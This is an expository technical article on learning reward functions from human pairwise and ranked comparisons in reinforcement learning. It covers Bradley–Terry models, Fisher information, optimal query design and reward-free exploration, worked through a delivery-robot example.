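# Choosing which comparisons to ask for when learning from trajectory and action preferences

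## Learning a reward from comparisons: the setting and its costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Someone has to specify the reward first, and nobody quite knows how to do that for tasks like driving politely or answering a question well. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns the reward from a person's judgments. The person compares two pieces of behavior and picks the better one, and a statistical model is used to infer a reward that would explain many such picks. Each pick takes human time and provides at most one bit of information, so it matters a good deal which pairs the person sees.

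Yue, Joachims and others studied an early version of the problem, the dueling bandit, from about 2009. In this setting, a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes only a noisy report of which one won. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and 700 answers per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

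### A delivery robot

The usual formal setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts $H$ steps. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

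Suppose a robot has five steps to carry a parcel from a depot to a front door. It can cut across the lawn, which takes three steps on grass and one to hand over the parcel. Or it can follow a paved path, which uses all five steps and runs past a bench. Half the time, somebody is standing at the bench. The robot can then squeeze past or wait a step until the person moves, but if it waits, it runs out of time to deliver the parcel.

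The feature vector $\phi(\tau)$ describes a trajectory $\tau$ with three numbers: whether the parcel arrived, how many steps the robot spent on grass, and how often it passed close to a person. The people whose preferences count weight these features by $\theta^* = (2, -0.5, -1)$, which the robot does not know. The total reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum $r(\tau) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(\tau) \rangle$.

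| Trajectory | Delivered | Grass steps | Close passes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, bench empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path, squeezes past | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Path, waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value $V^\pi$ of a policy is the expected total reward of its trajectories. Taking the path, squeezing past when necessary, earns 2 half the time and 1 the other half, so its value is 1.5. Crossing the lawn has value 0.5. The highest value of any policy, $V^*$, is 1.5.

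The robot controls its trajectories only indirectly, through its policy. It cannot arrange for the bench to be empty, for example. The robot has to reach a trajectory before showing it for comparison. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives this indirect control as one reason why choosing comparisons is harder here than in bandits.

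### Two kinds of query

In a trajectory query, a labeler sees two whole trajectories and says which is better. In an action query, the labeler sees one state and two actions available there, and says which action is better.

Action queries need a little more care, because how good an action is depends on what happens next. The robot at the occupied bench, for example, can wait or squeeze past. Waiting earns 0 on the immediate step and squeezing past earns $-1$, so waiting is better if only that step counts. If later rewards count too, squeezing past is better, because it is worth $-1 + 2 = 1$ and waiting is still worth 0. Theoretical work assumes that the labeler counts later rewards, but papers differ on which policy earns them. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, assume that the expert judges each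 action by the reward that the expert's own policy would go on to earn. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the labeler judges by the optimal advantage, which supposes optimal play from then on.

### From answers to a reward

To learn from answers, one needs an assumption about how people produce them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference in total reward:

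$$\Pr(\tau^1 \succ \tau^0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict the chance of winning from a difference in points. When the reward is linear in the features, the probability becomes $\sigma(\langle \theta^*, x\rangle)$, where $x = \phi(\tau^1) - \phi(\tau^0)$ is the feature difference. When the choice is between squeezing past and crossing the lawn, $x = (0, -3, 1)$ and the reward difference is 0.5, so a labeler prefers the path about 62% of the time.

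Given $n$ queries with feature differences $x_i$ and answers $y_i$ (1 if the labeler preferred the first trajectory, 0 otherwise), the standard estimate of $\theta^*$ is the $\theta$ that maximizes the log-likelihood

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\langle\theta, x_i\rangle) + (1-y_i)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta, x_i\rangle) \Big].$$

This is ordinary logistic regression. The function is concave in $\theta$, so standard solvers find the maximum quickly. Theorists usually also cap the length of $\theta$, because otherwise the estimate can grow without bound. After a single answer, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ grows in the direction that the answer favors. The same loss applies when the reward model is a neural network, but the function is no longer concave in the parameters.

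Suppose 100 labelers compare squeezing past with crossing the lawn, and 62 prefer squeezing past. The fit will set $-3\theta_2 + \theta_3$ to $\log(62/38) \approx 0.49$, close to the true 0.5. But it can't determine $\theta_1$, the worth of a delivery, because both robots delivered the parcel. A thousand more answers to the same query would only make the estimate of $-3\theta_2 + \theta_3$ more precise. Worse, comparing a robot that waits at the bench with one that never leaves the depot gives $x = (0,0,0)$, so both answers are equally likely whatever the weights are, and neither gives any information about them.

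The model is an idealization. It rules out cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward difference grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues accounted for such errors by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

People's answers to comparisons are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 tuned on human rankings of its responses. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. As a rough estimate, if every pair were equally hard and all labelers shared one reward, each labeler would pick the better response about 84% of the time, and one answer would convey only a little over a third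 of a bit about which response is better.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Only the difference $r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^0)$ enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward changes no probability, and no number of answers can determine that constant. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fix the constant by convention, requiring the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their fitted reward so that responses written by labelers had an average reward of zero.

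Adding a constant $c$ to every trajectory's return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because every policy's value also rises by $c$. This requires $c$ to be the same for all trajectories, which comparisons of short clips don't guarantee. When all clips have equal length, a constant added to the reward at each step cancels out of every comparison. If episodes can end early, that constant still affects which policy is best, since a positive one favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter episodes. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their environments because the ending of an episode reveals information about the task, but the change also prevents this problem.

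Comparisons can also leave it unclear how reward is distributed within a trajectory. If the robot gains one point for reaching the bench and loses one for leaving it, the total for every completed trip stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with discounted rewards, unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for rearrangements of this kind and the reward of transitions that the agent can never reach. Neither affects the best policy in that environment. But if the owner later takes down a hedge and opens a new route, the old comparisons may not determine the reward for taking it.

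Noise in the answers helps. A labeler who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, while the frequency of a Bradley–Terry labeler's answers also reveals how far apart their total rewards are. Sometimes the order is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose the penalty for a close pass is raised to 1.8, so that squeezing past totals 0.2. The order is now empty bench, lawn, squeezing past, waiting, whether the penalty for a grass step is 0.5 or 0.1. At 0.5, the path is best, with an average of 1.1 against 0.5 for the lawn. At 0.1, the lawn is best, with 1.7. Only the sizes of the gaps between totals distinguish the two cases. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which is a strong assumption about human error.

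The discussion so far assumes unlimited data on every pair. With a finite budget, an unbalanced set of queries is the more pressing danger. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, for every number of comparisons above one. When the data have already been collected, they penalize options that the data cover poorly. A learner that can still ask questions can instead cover those options, but it needs a record of the directions it has already asked about, which the design matrix provides.

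### Three costs

Learning from comparisons requires human answers, runs in the environment, and computing time. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) seek algorithms that use little of all three. They note that earlier methods with good regret guarantees were computationally intractable even for problems with finitely many states.

The first two costs are easy to confuse. The label count is the number of human answers, and the rollout count is the number of trajectories, or trajectory pairs, that the learner collects from the environment. The two are equal if an algorithm shows a labeler every pair it generates, but they can differ. The robot can walk the path a thousand times to learn how often the bench is occupied without anyone watching. Conversely, 100 stored trajectories yield 4,950 possible pairs that a person could compare. Zhan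 and colleagues therefore count trajectory pairs and answers separately, and design their method to need fewer answers.

How scarce labels are depends on how they are counted. Wu and Sun point to InstructGPT's "mere 30K instances of human feedback", tiny next to the text used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total. But those pairs are far from independent, and a ranking of nine conveys at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate answers could. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate data, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

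An older calculation weakens the case for saving labels first. For their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels, which took five hours of work at the US minimum wage, cost about $36. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of labels further. That estimate applies to video game clips that anybody can judge in a few seconds. By contrast, the InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a chat room. Rollouts can be expensive too, as they are on a real delivery robot but not a simulated one. The case for saving labels first is therefore strong when judging takes skill and the environment is cheap to run, and weaker otherwise.

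Labeling can also involve waiting, which the number of labels doesn't measure. If each query depends on the previous answer, the labeler has to wait while the agent trains. Ten thousand queries prepared in advance can instead be divided among a hundred people working at the same time.

### Suboptimality and regret

There are two common ways to score a learner. Suboptimality looks only at the policy $\hat\pi$ that comes out at the end:

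$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = V^* - V^{\hat\pi}.$$

Regret adds up what the learner lost along the way. If it runs policies $\pi_t^0$ and $\pi_t^1$ in round $t$ to produce a pair of trajectories, then over $T$ rounds

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(2V^* - V^{\pi_t^0} - V^{\pi_t^1}\big).$$

This is the form that Wu and Sun use; Schlaginhaufen and colleagues divide it by two.

Regret is the right measure if the runs during learning have real consequences, as when a robot learns while delivering parcels to customers. If the robot practices in a simulator, or a language model's bad drafts reach only paid labelers, mistakes during learning don't matter and suboptimality is the right measure.

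Keeping regret low and finding a good final policy can require different comparisons. If the robot spends 100 rounds comparing the lawn policy with the path policy, it loses 1 per round, for a regret of 100, but it may well finish with the right policy and a suboptimality of zero. If it instead runs the path policy in both slots every time, its regret is zero, but half of its pairs have identical features and the other half give information only about the penalty for a close pass. It never learns the penalty for grass, and if there were none, the lawn policy would be worth 2 and would beat the path policy. The robot is therefore doing well by luck and can't find that out from its comparisons. Wu and Sun address a version of this problem by comparing a trajectory from the newest policy with one from the previous policy, because two runs of the same policy become more alike as the policy converges.

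A bound on regret implies that the policies were good on average, so one picked at random from the run is good in expectation. People usually want to deploy the last policy, but the bound gives no guarantee for it, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note. They therefore analyze suboptimality separately.

### What the designer has to decide

A designer first has to decide whether the labeler will compare whole trajectories, clips or single actions. The number of labels can be a misleading measure of human effort, because some comparisons take longer than others. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught more per clip but less per frame. Very short clips used labelers' time inefficiently, since people needed a while just to understand the situation. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many answers as Akrour and colleagues had in earlier work on whole trajectories,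 using less than ten times the human time.

The pairs can also come from different sources. A stored data set supplies them without running the environment, but its contents limit what can be learned, and someone must have explored well enough to collect it. Fresh rollouts can cover regions where the data are thin, but they require running the environment. The designer can choose the policies that generate them before seeing any answers, as in the method of Zhan and colleagues, or the agent can use the policy it currently estimates to be best.

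Fixing all the queries in advance lets labelers work in parallel. Asking one at a time lets each answer inform the choice of the next query, but the labeler has to wait while it is chosen. Asking in batches allows some parallel work and still lets earlier answers inform later queries.

Finally, the designer's choice of reward model determines what makes a good query. With known features and a linear reward, the designer can tell in advance from the vector $x$ which combination of weights an answer will give information about. But if the neighbors also dislike noise, and no feature records noise, no choice of queries will teach the robot to be quiet. A neural network can pick up on things that nobody listed, but it has no fixed $x$, so the designer needs another way to estimate how much an answer would add. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks and asked about the clips on which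 the networks' predictions disagreed most.

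## How to measure what a comparison will teach

How much we learn from an answer depends on the feature difference $x$ and on how predictable the answer is. The Fisher information combines the two. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true weights. If the curvature is high, slightly different weights would fit the answers noticeably worse, so the estimate is unlikely to be far from the true weights.

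### The information in one answer

Write $z = \langle\theta, x\rangle$ for the reward difference in a single query. The log-likelihood of the answer $y$ is $y\log\sigma(z) + (1-y)\log\sigma(-z)$. Its first derivative in $z$ is $y - \sigma(z)$, the answer minus its predicted probability. Its second derivative is $-\sigma'(z)$, where $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is the slope of the logistic function. The answer $y$ has dropped out, so the curvature is the same whichever way the labeler answers. Going from $z$ back to the weights brings in one factor of $x$ for each derivative, and the Fisher information of the query is

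$$I(x) = \sigma'\big(\langle\theta^*, x\rangle\big)\, x x^\top.$$

The outer product $xx^\top$ is a matrix with $x_i x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For the delivery robot's choice between squeezing past and crossing the lawn, $x = (0,-3,1)$ and the slope is 0.235, so

$$I(x) = 0.235\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 9 & -3\\ 0 & -3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is zero because both robots deliver the parcel.

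The slope is largest, at 1/4, when the two options are equally good. It falls to 0.105 at a reward difference of 2 and to 0.007 at a difference of 5, where nearly every labeler gives the same answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a good query has a large feature difference and an outcome that is not too certain.

These two aims conflict. Doubling $x$ quadruples the outer product, but it also doubles the reward difference, which lowers the slope. Along any one direction, the information peaks at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the labeler picks the better option 92% of the time. The common advice to ask about close calls therefore holds only among pairs whose feature differences are about equally long, because two nearly identical trajectories are also a close call, and comparing them is almost useless.

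The information from a comparison also depends on who labels it. If a labeler answers with probability $\sigma(\beta z)$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent answers, the information is $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta z)\,xx^\top$. On a close call, where $z$ is near 0, a labeler with twice the $\beta$ therefore provides about four times as much information.

### Adding up the answers

Information from independent answers adds up, so after $n$ queries the total is $I_n = \sum_i \sigma'(\langle\theta^*,x_i\rangle)\,x_i x_i^\top$. With many answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately normal around $\theta^*$ with covariance $I_n^{-1}$, so the estimated reward difference for a pair $x$ has variance close to $x^\top I_n^{-1}x$. This formula also applies to pairs that nobody has compared, which is the main benefit of having features.

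The approximation can be poor when there are few answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) proves a bound that also covers smaller samples. Under mild conditions, the expected squared error of a regularized estimate is at most $(1-r)^{-4}$ times the inverse of the regularized information, where $r$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the problem. The factor is already 16 at $r = 0.5$.

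The design matrix leaves out the slopes:

$$V_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible even when some directions have no queries yet. The norm $\|x\|_{V_n^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_n^{-1}x}$ measures the remaining uncertainty about a comparison. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $\theta^*$ lies in the ellipsoid $\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{V_n} \le \beta_n\}$ around the estimate $\hat\theta$. The error in any estimated reward difference is therefore at most $\beta_n\|x\|_{V_n^{-1}}$. The factor $\beta_n$ grows slowly with the number of queries but is the same for every pair, so the norm alone determines which pairs are the most uncertain.

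With $\lambda = 1$, the 100 answers about squeezing past and crossing the lawn reduce the squared norm of that comparison from 10 to 0.01. But at the occupied bench, the robot has to choose between squeezing past and waiting. For that comparison, $x = (1,0,1)$, and the answers reduce the squared norm only from 2 to 1.9.

### Optimal designs

Suppose the designer has a set of candidate pairs and gives each feature difference $x$ a share $\pi(x)$ of the queries. Leaving the slopes aside for now, the information per query is $V_\pi = \sum_x \pi(x)\,xx^\top$. One allocation may be better in some directions and worse in others, so the designer has to choose a single number to optimize. The usual choices are:

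| Criterion | What the designer does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Maximize $\det V_\pi$ | Volume of the confidence ellipsoid for the weights |
| G-optimal | Minimize $\max_x x^\top V_\pi^{-1}x$ | Largest variance of any reward difference in the set |
| A-optimal | Minimize $\operatorname{tr} V_\pi^{-1}$ | Sum of the variances of the individual weights |

A-optimality depends on units. If the designer measures grass in meters instead of steps, the A-optimal allocation can change, but the D- and G-optimal allocations stay the same. Schacht and colleagues also consider V-designs, which minimize error only in the directions the designer cares about.

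D- and G-optimality look like different goals, but Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they have the same solution. If the candidate feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, the following statements are equivalent:

- $\pi^*$ maximizes $\log\det V_\pi$.
- $\pi^*$ minimizes $\max_x x^\top V_\pi^{-1}x$.
- $\max_x x^\top V_{\pi^*}^{-1}x = d$.

To see where $d$ comes from, average the variances using the shares as weights:

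$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,x^\top V_\pi^{-1}x = \operatorname{tr}\Big(V_\pi^{-1}\sum_x \pi(x)\,xx^\top\Big) = \operatorname{tr}(I) = d.$$

The largest variance is at least the average, so no allocation can bring it below $d$. The allocation with the largest determinant brings it to exactly $d$. Adding weight to a pair $x$ raises $\log\det V_\pi$ at the rate $x^\top V_\pi^{-1}x$, which is the pair's variance. If this rate were above $d$ for some pair, moving a little weight to that pair would increase the determinant, which is already as large as possible. So no pair's variance exceeds $d$.

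In the simplest case, there are $d$ feature differences, each of length one along its own feature. The best allocation splits the queries evenly among them. Each difference then gets $1/d$ of the queries, so the variance along its feature is $d$ times what it would be if it got them all.

Standard solvers can maximize $\log\det V_\pi$ because it is concave in the shares, and by the theorem the solution also minimizes the worst-case variance. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) shows that some optimal allocation uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct queries. With ten features, 55 distinct pairs are enough even if the pool holds a million.

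However, asking about the same 55 pairs repeatedly is efficient only if the answers are independent and the features capture everything that matters. It also leaves little data for checking whether the features do.

### What a budget buys

Suppose there are ten features, and the designer wants a standard error of at most 0.1 on every reward difference in the set. If all the comparisons are nearly even, every slope is about 1/4, and $N$ optimally allocated answers give a largest variance of $d/(0.25N)$. Setting this equal to $0.1^2$ gives

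$$\frac{10}{0.25\,N} = 0.01, \qquad N = 4{,}000.$$

For a nearly even comparison, an error of 0.1 in the reward difference moves the predicted choice probability by about 2.5 percentage points. Estimating one pair's reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers, and estimating ten independent directions takes 4,000, regardless of how many pairs are in the set. A standard error of 0.2 would take only 1,000 answers for all ten directions. If the reward differences were all around 2, the slope of the choice probability would be 0.105, and a standard error of 0.1 would take about 9,500 answers.

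The calculation applies to each reward difference separately. The error is larger if all of them must be accurate at the same time. For ratings with noise of a fixed size, Mukherjee and colleagues derive a squared error of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, for a finite set and of order $d^2/n$ for an infinite one.

How much a design saves over random sampling depends on the pool. Suppose that 90% of the pairs differ by one unit along feature 1 and 10% by one unit along feature 2, that $\lambda = 1$, and that the designer can buy 100 labels.

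| Allocation | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels at random (on average) | 91 | 11 |
| 100 labels split evenly | 51 | 51 |
| 500 labels at random (on average) | 451 | 51 |

The weights are the diagonal entries of the design matrix, and the squared norm of each comparison is one over its weight. Random sampling needs about 500 labels to learn as much about the rare direction as the even split does, and 450 of them go to the common direction. The gap grows as the direction becomes rarer. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which only one of $L$ queries involves a particular feature. Their error bound grows in proportion to $L$ with uniform sampling but does not depend on $L$ with an optimal design. They also note that uniform sampling is known to be competitive when the features already cover the space fairly evenly.

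Giving the rare direction half the labels is best if every comparison has to be accurate. If errors instead matter in proportion to how often each kind of pair occurs in the pool, random sampling is slightly better than the even split, with an average squared norm of 0.0190 compared with 0.0196. A split of roughly 75 to 25 is better than both, at 0.0157.

### When the best design depends on the reward

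These calculations either ignored the slopes or assumed they were all equal. In general, the slope depends on $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle$, so the designer would need to know the reward to choose the best queries for learning it. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one particular value of the parameters. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) traces this notion to work by Chernoff in 1953.

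One option is to drop the slopes and optimize $V_\pi$. The resulting design is reward-agnostic, so the designer can compute it before anyone has answered a question. One justification is that every slope equals 1/4 when $\theta = 0$, so the Bradley–Terry information is proportional to that of an ordinary linear model, as *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) points out. Mukherjee and colleagues justify it differently, by replacing the slopes with a lower bound, so they maximize an amount of information that the queries are certain to provide.

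Schacht and colleagues replace each choice probability $p$ with its average under an uninformative prior, which is one half for pairs. But the information in an answer depends on $p(1-p)$, whose average is below the 1/4 that this replacement gives, especially for pairs that are far apart. The replacement therefore still overrates comparisons in which one option is likely to be strongly favored.

If every slope lies between $1/\kappa$ and 1/4, a design that ignores the slopes has a largest variance at most $\kappa/4$ times the best achievable. For reward differences of up to 2, $\kappa$ is about 9.5, so this design needs at most 2.4 times as many labels as the best one. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\kappa$ grows.

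The other way out is to re-plan. The designer asks a first round of questions, estimates $\theta^*$, uses the estimate to fill in the slopes, and computes a new design for the remaining labels. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with pairwise comparisons and 500 labels, averaged over 100 runs:

| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes dropped | 15.8 | 0.107 |
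| Re-planned after 400 labels | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Re-planned after 300 labels | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Re-planned after 200 labels | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Re-planned after 100 labels | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Computed from the true reward | 9.2 | 0.092 |

The simpler design was the better choice, at least in this test. Re-planning early did a lot of harm, probably because 100 answers are too few to estimate so many weights well. Re-planning late barely changed the ranking loss, which is the average number of pairs per question that the fitted model puts in the wrong order. Even perfect knowledge of the reward would have reduced the prediction error by only about 40%.

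Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a G-optimal design, recompute the allocation after each round, and stop tracking a pair once it is clear which option is better. After the last round they ask all the queries again, because their confidence bound requires queries chosen without regard to the answers used in the final fit. The theory is far from practical, since with ten features the algorithm's constants require more than 100,000 labels in the first stage alone.

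Zhao and Jun's criticism of the standard criteria is more useful. D- and G-optimality depend only on the widths of the confidence intervals. But if the aim is to know which option in each pair is better, a pair whose interval lies entirely above zero needs no more labels, even if the interval is wide. They therefore propose choosing the pair for which the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated reward difference is largest.

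They compare the two approaches on $d$ separate directions, where all but one of the reward differences are 1 and the last is a small number $\epsilon$. Selecting by width takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while their rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,000 labels versus 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

However, an agent choosing between policies may need to know more than the winner of each pair, as the delivery robot did when the penalty for a close pass was 1.8. The widths still matter for that choice.

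### Choosing queries one at a time

An optimal allocation consists of fractions, and finding the best whole-number allocation is a hard combinatorial problem. A greedy rule is much simpler. It relies on the identity

$$\det(V + xx^\top) = \det(V)\,\big(1 + \|x\|^2_{V^{-1}}\big),$$

which means that the query with the largest norm also increases the determinant the most. The procedure is:

1. Start with $V = \lambda I$.
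2. Compute $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ for every candidate pair and select the pair with the largest value.
3. Add $xx^\top$ to $V$, update the inverse, and repeat until the budget runs out.

No step depends on the answers, so the designer can choose all the comparisons in advance. In the pool with the rare direction, the squared norms for features 1 and 2 both start at 1. Selecting a pair along feature 1 lowers that feature's squared norm to 1/2, so the next pair comes from feature 2. The rule keeps alternating, which splits the labels evenly between the two features.

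The greedy rule is generally only approximately optimal. The gain in $\log\det V$ from adding a given query shrinks as the set of earlier queries grows, a property called submodularity. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the rule to pick queries from batches of trajectory pairs. They cite a classical result that, when $\lambda$ is greater than one, the rule achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum log-determinant.

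The same identity limits how often a query can be surprising, meaning that its norm is large at the moment of asking. Multiplying the identity over $n$ queries and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^n \log\big(1 + \|x_t\|^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}\big) = \log\frac{\det V_n}{\det V_0} \le d\log\Big(1 + \frac{n}{d\lambda}\Big),$$

where the last step assumes feature differences of length at most one. It holds because the determinant is largest when the queries cover all directions equally. The left side has $n$ terms, but the right side grows only logarithmically in $n$, so most of the terms must be small. This is the elliptical potential argument. It holds for any sequence of queries, however the learner chose them.

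A query at least doubles the determinant if its squared norm is at least 1. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) proves that there can be at most $\frac{2d}{\log 2}\log\big(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda\log 2}\big)$ such queries, no matter how many questions the learner asks. For $d = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 25 queries. For feature differences of length up to $L$, a similar bound in *Bilinear Exponential Family of MDPs* (2022) grows only with the logarithm of $L^2/\lambda$.

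Answers can stop being surprising while the learner still has no information about some directions, as happens when it keeps asking the same question. The greedy rule avoids this because it always asks about the most uncertain pair in the pool. If that pair has a small norm, so does every other pair, and norms never increase as queries accumulate. With $d = 10$, $\lambda = 1$ and 4,000 queries, the argument guarantees that every squared norm in the pool is below about 0.015. This bound is six times the $d/n = 0.0025$ that an optimal allocation achieves, although the greedy rule may do better than its guarantee.

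Regret bounds use the argument slightly differently. The loss in each round is at most a multiple of the norm, and the sum of the norms over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, which is the usual source of the $\sqrt{T}$ in such bounds. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) cites a matching lower bound by Li and colleagues for one dimension, so a sharper version of the lemma cannot improve the dependence on $T$.

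### Ranked lists

A labeler can also rank several answers to a question at once. Mukherjee and colleagues extend optimal design to this case using the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, the labeler picks an item as the best of $K$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next best from the remaining items in the same way, until all are ranked. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

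When each query is a list of $K$ items instead of a pair, the matrix $A_i$ for list $i$ has one column for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ feature differences between its items, and the information per query becomes $V_\pi = \sum_i \pi(i)A_iA_i^\top$. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still holds if the variance of a single pair is replaced by the sum of the variances within a list. The smallest achievable maximum of this sum over lists is again $d$. Their algorithm, Dope, computes the D-optimal shares without the slopes, draws lists at random according to those shares, fits the weights to the rankings, and sorts every list by estimated reward.

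The design selects whole lists, so it cannot pick out the one informative pair and skip the rest. The error bound also contains a factor of $K^6$, which makes long lists look like a poor choice, but Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not be tight in $K$.

In experiments, Dope needed considerably fewer rankings than the alternatives, which included uniform sampling. The table shows how many rankings it took to reach the lowest loss that the best alternative achieved:

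| Data | Questions | Answers per question | Features | Dope | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

Nectar and Anthropic are public collections of questions with answers to compare. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the Plackett–Luce model to each collection and simulated rankings from it instead of collecting new ones from people. The savings were therefore measured only for labelers who behave exactly as the model assumes.

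## Choosing trajectory pairs before asking anyone

The greedy rule selects pairs from a pool, but an agent that controls its trajectories only through its policy has to build that pool first. It could do so by acting at random. That may be enough in a small yard, but *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) points out that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a far corner of an environment. If the only grass is in that corner and the agent never gets there, no pair in the pool will give information about grass.

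So the agent has to search among policies instead of trajectories. It can compare policies by their expected features, $\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)]$. For a robot that takes the path and squeezes past when necessary, $\phi(\pi) = (1, 0, 0.5)$. But computing the 0.5 requires knowing how often the bench is occupied, which the robot doesn't know at first.

The REGIME algorithm of Zhan and colleagues deals with these problems in order. The agent first learns how the environment behaves, then plans which pairs of policies to run, and only then asks people for their preferences.

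### Learning the environment without a reward

REGIME starts by calling a reward-free oracle, a subroutine that explores the environment and returns an estimate $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities. With high probability, the estimate has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi, P^*}\big\|\hat P_h(\cdot\mid s,a) - P^*_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1 \le \epsilon'$$

for every policy $\pi$ under consideration and every step $h$, where $P^*$ is the truth. The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy actually visits. The oracle may therefore be badly wrong about a state that no policy reaches often.

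Jin and colleagues show how to explore in this way when there are finitely many states. For each state and step, they define a reward that is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and they run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it. This produces policies that are good at reaching that state at that step. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random, so that it tries all of them. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from the collection, counts where each action led, and uses the frequencies as $\hat P$.

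With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the agent can ignore any state that every policy reaches with probability below $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and each visit can affect the total reward by at most $H$, so ignoring these states changes a policy's value by at most $\epsilon/2$.

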